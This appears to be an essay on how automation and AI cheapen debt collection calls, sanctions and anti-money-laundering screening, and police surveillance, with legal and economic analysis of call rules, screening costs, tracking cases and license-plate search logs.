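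### Automatic dialers and the seven-call rule

Most debt collection still happens by telephone, and human callers used to spend much of their day dialing numbers that nobody answered. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an automatic dialer avoids this at a Chinese lender. Three times a day, the system calls borrowers who are a few days late and passes each answered call to whichever employee is free. Because employees no longer wait for borrowers to pick up, the number of calls can grow far faster than the number of staff. The time employees have to talk to borrowers then becomes the bottleneck.

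American law restricts the technology debt collectors can use to make calls, as well as the number of calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids using an automatic dialing system, or an artificial or recorded voice, to call a cell phone unless the person called has agreed. Recipients can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. A class action can combine thousands of calls, so calls that cost little to make can lead to large damages. Class actions made up 68 percent of the 222 suits filed under the act in December 2025, according to JD Supra's *December 2025 Litigation Update*.

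The act has large gaps, however. In 2021 the Supreme Court limited the definition of an automatic dialing system to equipment that generates numbers randomly or in sequence, which excludes most collectors' dialers because they work from lists of debtors. The act still covers artificial voices, and in 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that these include AI voices. But the commission also treats a phone number on a credit application as consent to calls about that debt, which means many borrowers have agreed without realizing it.

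Since November 2021, the CFPB's seven-call rule has presumed that a collector is breaking the law if it calls someone more than seven times in seven days about one debt, or calls again within seven days of speaking to them about it. A collector can try to rebut the presumption. The rule covers debt buyers and collection agencies but generally not lenders collecting their own loans, and texts and emails don't count toward the seven. It also doesn't limit how many debts a firm pursues. A person with three debts could get 21 calls a week, and a collector with a cheaper way of calling could call more people while staying within the rule.

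Evidence of the rule's effect is limited. Collectors don't have to publish how many calls they make, so the totals before and after 2021 are uncertain. Consumer complaints nearly doubled from roughly 159,000 in 2024 to over 302,000 in 2025, according to JD Supra. But these complaints concern more than phone calls, and AI may have made them easier to write.

### What happened when a lender used AI callers

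The lender that Choi and colleagues studied introduced AI callers in 2018 to handle its volume of cases and save labor. The AI had an obviously synthetic voice. It sorted each reply into one of seven categories, such as a promise to pay or a request for more time, and answered from a script. The data cover more than 22 million cases that entered collection between April 2021 and November 2022.

One comparison uses the lender's rule for small debts. If a borrower had 300 yuan (about $42) or less of principal left, AI normally kept the case permanently. Debts just above 300 yuan went to human callers by the sixth day. Borrowers just above and below the limit were otherwise much alike, so a jump in repayment there shows the effect of the caller. In an analysis of over a million cases of between 100 and 500 yuan, AI had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount after a month and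 about 5 points less after a year.

For larger debts, the lender ran an experiment on a random tenth of borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time. It randomly assigned half of them to human callers throughout. AI called the other half from day 2 to day 5, and then people took over. By day 5, the AI group had repaid 12 percentage points less. Human calls then narrowed the gap to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but the remaining gap barely changed over the next 11 months. Borrowers who had started with AI were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of their next twelve monthly payments.

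Human callers made more calls in those first days, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. On the first call a borrower answered, AI got a promise to pay 21 percentage points less often than human callers did, and borrowers broke more of the promises they made to it. Choi and colleagues suggest that breaking your word to a machine feels less wrong. Better software brought in little more money. After an upgrade in 2021, AI collected 3 points more in the first five days, but human callers then collected 3 points less on day 6 because AI had already collected the easy debts.

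AI was less cost-effective than human callers, except on small debts, where it was equally cost-effective. This comparison counts only callers' salaries and leaves out the costs of developing the AI and of recruiting and managing people. The salaries averaged about 5,000 yuan ($700) a month, so AI would compare better in a country with higher wages.

AI's clearest effect on call volume was that it kept calling for longer. In the first 25 days, human callers rang small debtors two to four times as often as AI did. Then they largely gave up, while AI kept making almost two calls a day for nearly a year to anyone who still owed money. A firm would be unlikely to pay a person to do that for $42. An American debt buyer calling at that rate would make nearly twice as many calls as the seven-call rule allows, though a lender collecting its own loans would generally be exempt. It is unknown how many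 of these small debts the lender had let go before 2018.

### Newer models and sellers' claims

The AI in those experiments was primitive by 2026 standards, and newer models are much more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at persuading people to donate some of a £1 bonus. The AI increased the share of the bonus that people donated by 14.7 percentage points more than the canvassers did. This weakens any claim that people will always be better than AI at getting money out of others. But donating part of a small bonus after a text chat is very different from repaying an overdue loan, partly because a donor doesn't have to follow through later on a promise to pay.

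Tests closer to debt collection are less favorable, though they use older models. *Everyone is unique* (2026) had 16 language models negotiate with a debtor simulated by a language model. Most offered affordable repayment plans but recovered less because they conceded too much. GPT-4o collected 85.5 percent, while o1-mini, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, collected 71 percent. No real borrower took part, so these figures are weak evidence of actual repayment.

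*Humanized AI Debt Collection and Repayments*, a product page from Moveo, which sells AI collectors, advertises a cost of $1 or less per case recovered and a 60 percent higher likelihood of payment, but doesn't name a comparison group. An industry blog post, FirstPoint Resources' *The Future of Debt Collection Shouldn't Forget the Human* (2026), says that AI voice agents can make thousands of contacts at once. That is believable as a description of capacity, but it doesn't show how many calls American collectors now make with AI. There seems to be no public count of those calls, or of any extra debts that firms pursue because of them.

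Banks are at least building such systems. *A Diverse and Effective Retrieval-Based Debt Collection System with Expert Knowledge* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes one, developed with China Merchants Bank's credit card center, that picks its replies from a library of real collectors' conversations. Software can also choose which borrowers human callers should ring. Choi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhou in which borrowers repaid more when an algorithm made that choice instead of collection officers.

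### Cheaper credit and politer calls

Supporters of cheap collection argue that it helps borrowers as a group. If lenders recover more of what people owe them, they can charge less or lend to people they would otherwise refuse. Some evidence supports the claim about lending. The economist Viktar Fedaseyeu found in 2020 that lenders recovered less and opened fewer new credit card accounts in American states that regulated collectors more strictly.

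The gain from automating the pursuit of old debts is likely to be small, though. Suppose a lender writes off 4 percent of its balances each year and sells them all at 3 cents on the dollar. If cheaper collection leads debt buyers to offer 5 cents, the lender gains 0.08 percent of its balances, which is tiny compared with a credit card rate of 20 percent. At the Chinese lender, AI recovered less than people did, and on most debts the savings in salaries didn't make up the difference, so there was no obvious saving to pass on. A larger gain is more plausible for loans so small that a lender would refuse to make them if it had to pay people to collect them.

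AI might also treat debtors better, because it doesn't lose its temper or work for a commission, and a regulator could check its script once instead of listening to thousands of calls. But the Chinese lender's script included telling borrowers short of cash to ask family or friends for a loan, and sometimes raising the possibility of contacting their parents or colleagues. A company can script pressure as easily as courtesy, and a borrower may be subjected to it twice a day for a year.

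## Sanctions lists and the screening of bank payments

Unlike debt collectors, who automate work they do for their own profit, banks screen customers and payments for sanctioned people on the government's behalf and at their own expense. This shifts a burden from the government to banks on a large scale, and it may tempt a government to ask for more screening than it would be willing to pay for.

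### What a designation does

When a government designates a person, company, ship or aircraft for sanctions, it puts them on a list and forbids its citizens and firms to deal with them. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main American list. According to *The Treasury 2021 Sanctions Review* (2021), a listed person still owns their money, but a bank must hold it in a blocked account that nobody can use without OFAC's permission. Gibson Dunn's *International Trade 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) explains that the restrictions also generally cover any unlisted company that listed parties together own at least half of, so banks have to find out who owns each company.

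To comply, a bank checks its customers and the parties to each payment against the list. Because people abbreviate and misspell names, screening software looks for similar names as well as exact matches. It scores how similar two names are, usually from 0 to 100, and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold the bank has chosen. An employee then compares other details, such as addresses and dates of birth, and either clears the alert or blocks the payment.

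One common method of comparing names counts the characters that must be added, removed or changed to turn one name into the other. It divides that count by the length of the longer name and subtracts the resulting percentage from 100 to get a score. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, give the example of Mellat Insurance Company, which is on OFAC's lists. A payment might name the same company as "Mellat Ins. Co.", which is 11 changes away from the 24-character listed name and scores 54. A different company called "Mellot Insurance Corp." scores 79 because its name is only 5 changes away.

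At a threshold of 80, the software misses the listed insurer. At 50, it catches the insurer but also stops the other company's payment, a false positive. No threshold would catch only the insurer, because the other company has the higher score. Expanding the abbreviations first would solve this case, but "St." can mean "street" or "saint". Allen and Hatfield add that such fixes are less reliable for names transliterated from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, the most common original languages on OFAC's lists.

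### Why the American list grew tenfold

The number of parties under American sanctions rose from 912 in 2000 to 9,421 in 2021, according to Morrison Foerster's *No Surprises, But Fascinating Statistics on the Growth of Sanctions* (2021), which takes the figures from the Treasury's review. These totals exclude parties removed from the list. OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, made over 12,000 designations in that time and reversed nearly 3,000.

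Annual additions then peaked. *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts 3,135 people and organizations added in 2024 and 1,764 in 2025, excluding ships and aircraft. In July 2026, OFAC added 178 and removed 133, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026).

Software might be partly responsible, because clerks with a printed list couldn't compare millions of payments with 9,000 names. The Treasury has to investigate and build a legal case to add a name, but it pays nothing when thousands of banks then search every payment for that name. The Clearing House (2017), a group owned by large banks, complained that the government had "effectively deputized" financial firms. It estimated that the largest firms' combined spending on fighting financial crime fell between the budget of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives and the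 much larger budget of the FBI.

Automated screening explains how the list could get so long, but it doesn't explain well when it grew. The Treasury's review dates the change to the attacks of September 11, 2001, after which sanctions became "a tool of first resort". Between 2000 and 2021, the number of laws and executive orders that authorize sanctions rose from 69 to 176, and the average number of parties listed under each rose from about 13 to 54. Software can't easily explain the new legal powers. It might have encouraged officials to use each power more heavily, but so might a more aggressive foreign policy.

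The yearly swings also follow foreign policy. In 2021, while the Biden administration reviewed its sanctions, OFAC made 765 designations and 787 removals, according to CNAS's *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2022). After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the U.S. government made about 1,800 Russia-related designations a year from 2022 to 2024. Total additions fell by 44 percent in 2025, when President Trump was seeking a peace deal with Moscow. There is no sign that screening became more expensive in 2021 or 2025.

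Fines, often given as another cause, mainly explain why banks screen so carefully, not why officials add names. OFAC's penalties rose from about $49 million in 2024 to over $265 million in 2025, according to Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement*, while additions to the list fell.

The Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, helps separate the explanations because banks don't enforce it. According to CNAS, it had an average of 110 additions a year from 2017 to 2019, 507 a year from 2022 to 2024, and 183 in 2025. Additions to the Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions list rose and fell together, which suggests that foreign policy drove both. But exporters use screening software too, so software could also have affected both lists. Better evidence would come from countries whose banks automated at different times, or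 from internal Treasury papers showing whether officials considered the cost to banks before adding a name. For now, the most likely explanation is that software made the Treasury's list workable at its current length, while wars and presidents determined how fast it grew.

The cost to banks has some influence on the list, but the effect is slow. In May 2026 the Treasury removed 76 outdated entries, including dead people, scrapped ships and people it had listed more than ten years earlier with too little information to identify them. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Begins Sanctions Modernization Effort by Removing Outdated Entries* acknowledges that firms spend heavily on reviewing false positives and low-risk matches. In July the Treasury removed another 84 entries and added identifying details to 22, according to its *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization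 Initiative*. The 160 removals equal about 5 percent of the names it added in 2024 alone.

### Millions of suspicious activity reports

Banks also have to look for money laundering by people who aren't on any list. Their software raises alerts about unusual patterns, such as several cash deposits just under $10,000. Banks must report any cash deposit above that amount. If an employee finds the activity suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), another part of the Treasury.

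FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million reports, about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in 2022 and fewer than 700,000 in 2004. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) counts 4.1 million for calendar year 2025. The difference between fiscal and calendar years can't explain a gap that large, so the two totals probably cover different things.

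Part of the early growth came from new rules that made casinos and money transfer businesses file reports. Inflation has also pushed more transactions above $5,000, the level at which banks must generally report, but its effect seems modest. FinCEN estimated that doubling the threshold would have cut reports by only 21 percent in 2018, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress. Ten firms filed about 45 percent of the reports in fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025), so a change in software or policy at a few large banks could noticeably move the national total.

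The Bank Policy Institute, a group representing large banks, surveyed banks about the labor involved in *Getting to Effectiveness*. In 2017 the participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, according to American Action Forum's *Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*, or about 25 alerts for every report. The banks employed over 14,000 people on this and related work and spent about $2.4 billion. That is $150 per alert, but the true cost must be lower because the same budget paid for other duties, including more than 5 million routine reports of large cash transactions.

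Much less is known about what the police do with the reports. In 2018 Greg Baer told a Senate committee, on behalf of large banks, that fewer than 10 percent of reports led to any follow-up, and close to zero for some kinds (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). If that held for the surveyed banks, fewer than one alert in 250 led to a report that an investigator followed up. Banks were lobbying for lighter rules at the time, and their figures may leave out investigators who searched the reports without contacting the bank.

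This happens often, according to FinCEN's figures. Government users searched its database, which includes suspicious activity reports, more than 63 million times in fiscal year 2025. In 88.6 percent of the investigations opened by the tax service's criminal division, the main subject appeared in some kind of bank report, but only 11.7 percent started from one. The first figure is probably high partly because FinCEN also receives over 21 million routine cash reports a year, which will include many business owners whether or not they have done anything wrong. Across five FBI programs, FinCEN counts about 20,000 suspicious activity reports that named people under investigation, or 0.4 percent of the year's total. Other agencies also use the reports, so the share that proves useful is higher, though nobody seems to know by how much.

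### How cheap reports can lose their value

In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, the economist Előd Takáts (2006) explains how more reports from banks could help the police less. In his model, a bank studies each transfer and forms an imperfect impression of whether it is money laundering. The bank can't pass on everything it knows, so the government sees only whether it filed a report. The government fines the bank if investigators later prove that an unreported transfer was laundering, but never for reporting an honest customer.

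Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank handles 1,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering, and that it judges 90 percent of each kind correctly. It will find 180 transfers suspicious, made up of 90 criminal ones and 90 of the 900 honest ones. Suppose also that investigators discover 2 percent of the laundering the bank doesn't report, and that the bank pays a $100,000 fine for each transfer they discover.

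| | Transfers that look suspicious | Transfers that look ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 180 | 820 |
| Actual laundering | 90 | 10 |
| Expected fine for not reporting one | $1,000 | $24 |
| Bank's choice if a report costs $100 | Report | Don't report |
| Bank's choice if a report costs $10 | Report | Report |

When a report costs $100 to file, the bank files 180 reports, half of them about real laundering. At $10, it reports all 1,000 transfers, and investigators learn no more than if it had reported none. Even at $100 a report, any fine above $410,000 would also make the bank report everything. But if the fine is too low, the bank won't study its transfers at all.

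In this model, the labor that goes into a report is useful because it makes the bank choose what to report. Takáts therefore warned that technology would probably make reports cheaper and less informative. He suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. The government could return the fee revenue to the banking industry as a whole, so the fee would cost banks little overall.

The American figures available to Takáts fit his theory. Fines rose about sixfold between 1996 and 2001 and reports climbed steeply, while federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. But the data cover only a few years, and prosecutors may have had other priorities after the 2001 attacks. Better evidence comes from Italy, where Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks' reports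 before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase wasn't limited to poor ones. This is consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts that pressure helps up to a point, but it shows that a rise in reports doesn't prove their value has fallen. American banks may be past that point, given that FinCEN's penalties came to $35 million in 2004 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2025.

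Examinations may put more pressure on banks to file reports than fines do. According to *Greg Baer Testimony* (2017), bank examiners aren't allowed to know which reports helped an investigation, so they judge a bank by what they can count, such as alerts, reports and compliance staff. A bank that wants a good grade would then have a reason to file more reports even if fines were low.

### Customers who cost too much to check

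Some customers trigger so many alerts that a bank would rather not have them. If clearing an alert costs $150, two alerts in a year make an account that earns the bank $200 annually unprofitable, even if the customer has done nothing wrong. Baer told the Senate committee that banks were leaving regions and lines of business that regulators considered high-risk, because compliance was expensive and mistakes could be disastrous.

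The Treasury acknowledged in its review that charities working in heavily sanctioned countries have trouble moving money through legitimate channels, and that small American firms may turn down business because they can't afford to comply. Morrison Foerster notes that the Treasury took weeks to issue general licenses for aid after the Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021. A license allows a bank to send a payment but doesn't require it to. A bank that turns away a charity loses only the fees, though the people expecting the aid may lose much more. Neither the Treasury nor Baer gave a count of closed accounts or abandoned payments, so the scale of the harm is uncertain.

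### Language models and name matching

Allen and Hatfield, who work at the Federal Reserve Board, tested whether language models could reduce false positives. They took 260 organization names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists, covering ten countries, including Australia, France and the United States. They paired each name or address with four entries: an identical one, an unrelated one, a variant of the same name or address, and a similar one that referred to something else. They used GPT-4o to help write the near matches, which they then reviewed. Eight other models, a larger and a smaller one from each of four developers, scored all 2,756 pairs from 0 to 100.

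At thresholds between 80 and 95, the larger models produced 92 percent fewer false positives on average than the best conventional method and found 11 percent more true matches. The smaller models cut false positives by 80 percent and found as many additional true matches as the larger ones. These relative figures don't translate directly into errors per thousand payments. Half the pairs in the test were true matches, while in a real bank hardly any would be. The test also left out personal names and the transliterated names that cause conventional software the most trouble. Newer models are probably more accurate, but someone would still have to test them on those names.

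The main drawback of the language models was their slowness. The larger ones took an average of 0.45 seconds per comparison, while conventional methods made 400 comparisons in about 7 milliseconds. A model would need more than an hour to compare one payment with all 9,421 parties on the 2021 list, one after another. Allen and Hatfield therefore used conventional software for the clear cases and a language model only for the doubtful ones. This cut the running time by 45 percent with no loss of accuracy.

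In *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026), OpenSanctions, a supplier of sanctions data, describes how it decides whether entries on two lists refer to the same person. One model makes a decision, another looks for reasons it might be wrong, and a person takes over if the models disagree. This arrangement will still miss any mistake that both models make.

### What banks may do with cheaper alerts

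If a model removes 92 percent of a bank's false positives, an office that used to clear 1,000 a day has 80 left. The bank could cut its staff, or keep them and screen about twelve times as much with the same workload. There is no good evidence yet about which option banks are choosing, but the penalties favor wider screening, because a missed match can bring a large fine while a needless alert takes only some staff time.

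A bank with spare capacity would have more to gain from checking additional lists, rechecking old accounts more often or tracing the owners of its corporate customers than from lowering the threshold. The models in the Federal Reserve study gave most pairs a score close to 0 or 100, so moving the threshold made little difference. The bank might also serve some of the charities it would once have turned away, although making alerts cheaper to review wouldn't remove its fear of a fine.

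Banks could also become less careful. Employees never see the alerts that a model dismisses, so a sanctioned company that the model wrongly clears could keep making payments for years unless the bank regularly has people check a sample of those alerts.

Suspicious activity reports carry a different risk. In Takáts's model, banks choose what to report because reporting is costly. A language model that drafts the reports would lower that cost. Banks could then file many more of them, and the next bottleneck would be the investigators who have to decide which ones to read.

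## Tracking people: from police officers in cars to cameras and AI analysts

Police used to be able to follow only a few people at a time, because secretly following one car takes several officers away from other work. Tracking devices, phone records and cameras have removed most of that labor. AI is now removing the labor of reviewing the resulting data.

### The hourly cost of following someone

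Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated how far the cost of tracking a person had fallen. They started with the pay and benefits of an average FBI agent, about $131,000 a year or $50 an hour. A suspect can easily spot or lose a single agent, so a covert team usually has about five agents, who surround the suspect and take over from one another depending on which way the suspect turns. Five agents cost $250 an hour and running their cars costs another $25, for a total of $275 an hour.

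A radio beeper hidden in the suspect's car lets two agents follow from a few miles away. A GPS device requires two agents only to install and remove it, and the monthly fee is $40. If the phone company supplies the location, no agent has to leave the office.

| Method | Agents needed | Total for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | 5 throughout | $184,800 | $275 |
| One car and a beeper | 2 throughout | $70,760 | $105 |
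| GPS device | 2, for two hours in total | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone tracking, T-Mobile | None in the field | $2,800 | $4.17 |
| Phone tracking, Sprint | None in the field | $30 | $0.04 |

Over 28 days, the five cars cost 770 times as much as the GPS device and about 6,000 times as much as the cheapest phone tracking. The phone companies' prices date from 2009. The estimates leave out equipment and the time agents spend studying the results. That time is short for one car's route but very long for video.

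The FBI had about 3,000 GPS devices in use in 2012. Bankston and Soltani calculate that following 3,000 people with teams of five would have taken 15,000 agents, and the FBI had 13,785. That calculation doesn't account for shifts. If agents worked 50-hour weeks, following everyone around the clock would have taken about 50,000 of them. Without GPS, the FBI might have followed some of these people part of the time, but it couldn't have followed most of them continuously.

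### A restraint that no law mentioned

The idea for the estimates came from a congressional hearing where, Soltani recalls in *The Cost of Surveillance*, a congressman asked how GPS tracking differed from following someone down the street. The legal scholar Harry Surden had already suggested an answer in *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007), which argues that society often relies on the difficulty of doing something instead of passing a law against it. For example, people expect the contents of a closed bag to stay private because nobody can see into it from a distance. A cheap scanner would end that privacy without any change in the law, and legislators might not notice, since they had never written the protection into law.

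The Supreme Court has used similar reasoning. The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a judge's warrant for anything that counts as a search. In 1983 the Court held that following a container of chloroform with a radio beeper wasn't a search, because anyone could have watched the car carrying it on public roads.

In *US v. Jones* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on FBI agents' use of GPS to track a suspected cocaine dealer's Jeep for 28 days. All nine justices called this a search, five of them because the agents had physically attached a device to the car. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the other four, argued that the long tracking itself violated privacy. He wrote that it would once have taken a large team, so police would have done it only in unusually important cases. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, one of the five, added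 that cheap, secret tracking escapes two ordinary checks on the police, "limited police resources and community hostility".

Six years later, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning to phone companies' location records. Police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's records. The majority noted that such records cost the police practically nothing and went back as far as five years, and held that police generally need a warrant to get them. The records do more than save labor, because officers can't follow someone retroactively, however many of them there are. The police also don't need to choose a suspect in advance, since the companies record everyone.

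### Problems with the tenfold test

Bankston and Soltani turned this reasoning into a rule of thumb: a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance cost before. Tracking a car with a beeper costs about 60 percent less than a covert car pursuit, so police would not need a warrant for it. GPS tracking costs far less than a tenth of what beeper tracking does, so they would need one. Both results match the Court's decisions in 1983 and 2012.

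They admit that the number ten is somewhat arbitrary. By their figures, a GPS device costs $240 for any period up to a month, while a beeper costs $200 plus $105 an hour. GPS becomes ten times cheaper only after about 21 hours, so the rule would let police track a car by GPS for an afternoon without a warrant. Justice Antonin Scalia made a similar complaint about Alito's opinion in *Jones*. He asked why four weeks was too long, and what the Court should do about two days of tracking a suspected seller of stolen electronics or six months of tracking a suspected terrorist. The test could also miss gradual change. Two new techniques that each cut the cost fivefold would together cut it by 96 percent, but neither would fail the test if courts compared each one only with the technique before it.

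Cost is also a poor measure of intrusion. A Stingray, a device that imitates a cell tower, collects the locations of nearby phones, including bystanders' phones, but it passes the test because two agents have to drive it around, which brings the cost to about $105 an hour. A speed camera that took over from officers using stopwatches could easily fail, although it would reveal much less about anyone's life. Bankston and Soltani propose cost as one factor among several, which seems right. A steep fall in cost is a good reason for a court to examine a technique, but the court still has to consider what the technique reveals.

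Cheap tools also help solve crimes. Surden acknowledges that practical barriers block harmless and useful conduct as well as harmful conduct. For example, a shortage of officers protects kidnappers as well as protesters. He suggests replacing a lost barrier with a narrower law aimed at the harmful uses. Alito (2018) dissented in *Carpenter v. United States* despite his opinion in *Jones*, warning that the ruling threatened "many legitimate and valuable investigative practices". He thought an order to hand over a company's records was very different from officers searching a home.

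The investigation behind the U.S. Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) shows how useful these tools can be. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, and the police learned little from witnesses and security footage except that he seemed to be talking on a cell phone. They got a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 meters of the credit union around the time of the robbery. The police narrowed the list in stages, had Google identify three people, and charged one of them.

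The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that getting phone location data is a search, according to *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* (Macdonald, 2026). The government had argued that a short period of data was too little to count. The majority replied that the protection doesn't depend on how much data the police take, a simpler rule than one based on hours or dollars. Police can still get the data with a warrant, but applying for one takes an officer's time and a judge's, so the ruling restores a little of the labor that the technology removed.

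### What police search for in license plate records

In *Carpenter*, the Court said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras. License plate readers are cameras too, and police across the United States search their records without a warrant. The largest body of public evidence concerns the company Flock Safety. Its cameras photograph every passing car, and software records the plate, color, make and model, along with the time and place. Officers can often search records shared by thousands of other agencies.

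A former police chief in Ridgeland, Mississippi, a town of about 25,000 people, compared a plate reader to an officer at the roadside with a pen and a notepad. Ridgeland has more than 50 cameras. Staffing 50 roadside posts day and night would take about 210 officers working 40-hour weeks, and someone would still have to search their notes.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained logs of more than 12 million Flock searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. That is about ten searches a day per agency. Have I Been Flocked, a volunteer website, reports 337 million searches. Its total may cover a longer period or count a search more than once if it appears in several agencies' logs, so EFF's figure is safer to use. Neither source has a figure for the years before the cameras, so the growth can't be expressed as a ratio like those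 for Australia's welfare checks.

Cameras record far more cars than police run searches. Log entries published by Have I Been Flocked show a single search covering 257,806 devices. If half of them read plates and each saw 2,000 vehicles a day (both guesses), they would record about 250 million sightings daily. EFF's logs contain about 40,000 searches a day, so nearly all the sightings would be of people no officer was looking for.

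Officers have used the system for much smaller matters than police departments usually mention when they buy it. In a later analysis, EFF found that school police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether pupils lived in the district. These made up more than half of the force's searches, and some covered over 5,800 camera networks nationwide. Officers at 26 agencies ran searches because of noise complaints, and several agencies used the system to check job applicants.

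A school district would be unlikely to pay someone to sit outside hundreds of homes, but a search takes an officer very little time. Some of the searches may have caught parents who lied about their address, which the police in Delhi Township, Ohio, say can be a felony. When EFF asked about 35 such searches there, the department didn't say how many had proved justified.

Other searches were more political. EFF found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches linked to protests. Police in Tempe, Arizona, looked for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period around one march. Border Patrol officers ran seven searches for a driver who had made a rude gesture at their vehicles and then, they alleged, braked in front of one. The news report *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* describes more than 4,000 searches with immigration-related reasons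 in the logs of Danville, Illinois, from June 2024 to May 2025. Federal immigration officers also got Flock data through local police, who ran searches for them or lent them logins. Techdirt reported that more than 80 agencies used stereotyped terms for Romani people in their searches, often without mentioning a suspected crime.

These are small shares of the total. Hundreds of protest searches are less than 0.01 percent of 12 million, and some were about threats against the protesters. But about 20 percent of the searches EFF reviewed were logged with only a vague reason, such as "investigation" or "suspect". That would be roughly 2.4 million searches whose purpose is unclear from the logs, far more than EFF could link to protests.

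Vague reasons also make personal misuse hard to find. *85 Searches* (DeFlock The USA, 2026) reports that a patrol officer in Alpharetta, Georgia, ran 85 searches to track two fellow officers, one of whom had been romantically linked to the patrol officer. North Little Rock, Arkansas, fired a sergeant for using plate data for personal purposes (DeFlock The USA, *Officer Fired for Misusing Flock Cameras*, 2026). DeFlock campaigns against the cameras, but the Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm, has also collected cases. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham, 2026) lists more than 100 incidents, including stalking and wrongful stops.

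A hundred incidents are few compared with millions of searches, but the count includes only incidents that came to light. Officers could stalk people before there were cameras, but following a former partner meant giving up evenings and risking being seen. Fradella (2026), in *The Trouble with Flock Cameras is the Surveillance System's Architecture*, blames the system's design as well as some of its users. The design does seem to matter, because officers can misuse the system easily when typing one word lets them search thousands of networks.

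EFF blames the lack of a warrant requirement for the growing range of reasons police search camera records. The law and the cameras probably both contributed. A nationwide search for a loud car would be impossible without the cameras. If the law required a warrant, an officer would have to explain to a judge why a noise complaint justified the search, and few would bother. Agencies also chose to share their records across the country, which gave each search more records to cover.

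### Whether plate readers solve crimes

Police and camera companies justify the plate readers mainly by the crimes they help solve. This is plausible for stolen cars, since a reader can report where a stolen car has just passed, and for robberies in which a witness remembers the car but not its driver. The logs include some serious cases, such as 22 searches that police in Wichita, Kansas, ran after a tip that someone planned to harm protesters.

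But the logs don't record what came of each search, so they can't show how many crimes the cameras helped solve. A company's count of cases in which officers used its cameras wouldn't show this either, because the officers might have solved some of those cases anyway. A better test would compare the share of crimes solved in similar towns before and after some of them installed cameras, separately for each type of crime. If the cameras helped solve many more car thefts, that would be a good argument for using them to search for stolen cars, but not for using them to check where schoolchildren live.

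### Footage that nobody had time to watch

A license plate is easy to search for because it is only a few characters. Ordinary video is much harder to use, and for decades cameras recorded far more than anyone could watch. Chicago has more than 32,000 linked cameras, which produce about 768,000 hours of video a day. The city would need about 134,000 people to watch it all, each viewing one camera at a time for 40 hours a week. That is almost ten times the number of FBI agents in 2013. Even if each person watched ten screens at once, the city would need more than 13,000 people.

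Cameras recorded more footage than police could review, which gave people some protection. Someone who walked past twenty cameras on the way to a clinic would appear in twenty recordings, but a detective would need a strong reason to spend days putting them together. The US military also had more drone footage than its analysts could review, a problem its Maven system was built to relieve.

*Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, a law review article, explains how software removes the limit. The software identifies the objects in each frame, such as people, cars, bags and hats, by comparing patterns of pixels with those it learned from labeled images. It stores what each object was, and when and where it appeared. An analyst can search for every white van or every man with an umbrella, and follow one of them back in time from camera to camera. The software can also raise an alert when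 it detects a gun, or movement in an empty park at 2 a.m.

Police in Hartford, Chicago and Savannah already watch screens backed by software of this kind. The Flock logs also include searches by appearance. In June 2025, the sheriff's office in Spokane County, Washington, searched 95 camera networks for a "work van", "bus" or "box truck", without a plate number. Newer AI models can answer questions about a scene without anyone having programmed those questions in advance.

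The cost of using such a model to watch video depends mainly on how many frames it examines. Suppose it looks at one frame a second, each frame counts as 250 tokens (the units in which AI companies charge), and a million tokens cost 10 cents. These are round numbers for illustration, not any company's prices. An hour of video then uses 900,000 tokens and costs 9 cents. The table compares this with a person who costs $25 an hour and watches one camera at a time.

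| | Person | AI, one frame a second | AI, one frame every ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour of video | $25 | $0.09 | $0.009 |
| 32,000 cameras for a day | $19.2 million | $69,000 | $6,900 |
| 32,000 cameras for a year | $7 billion | $25 million | $2.5 million |

No city would spend $7 billion a year on watching its cameras, but a large one might spend $25 million. Checking each camera every ten seconds would miss a quick theft but usually spot a parked van. Prices may keep falling, as they have in recent years.

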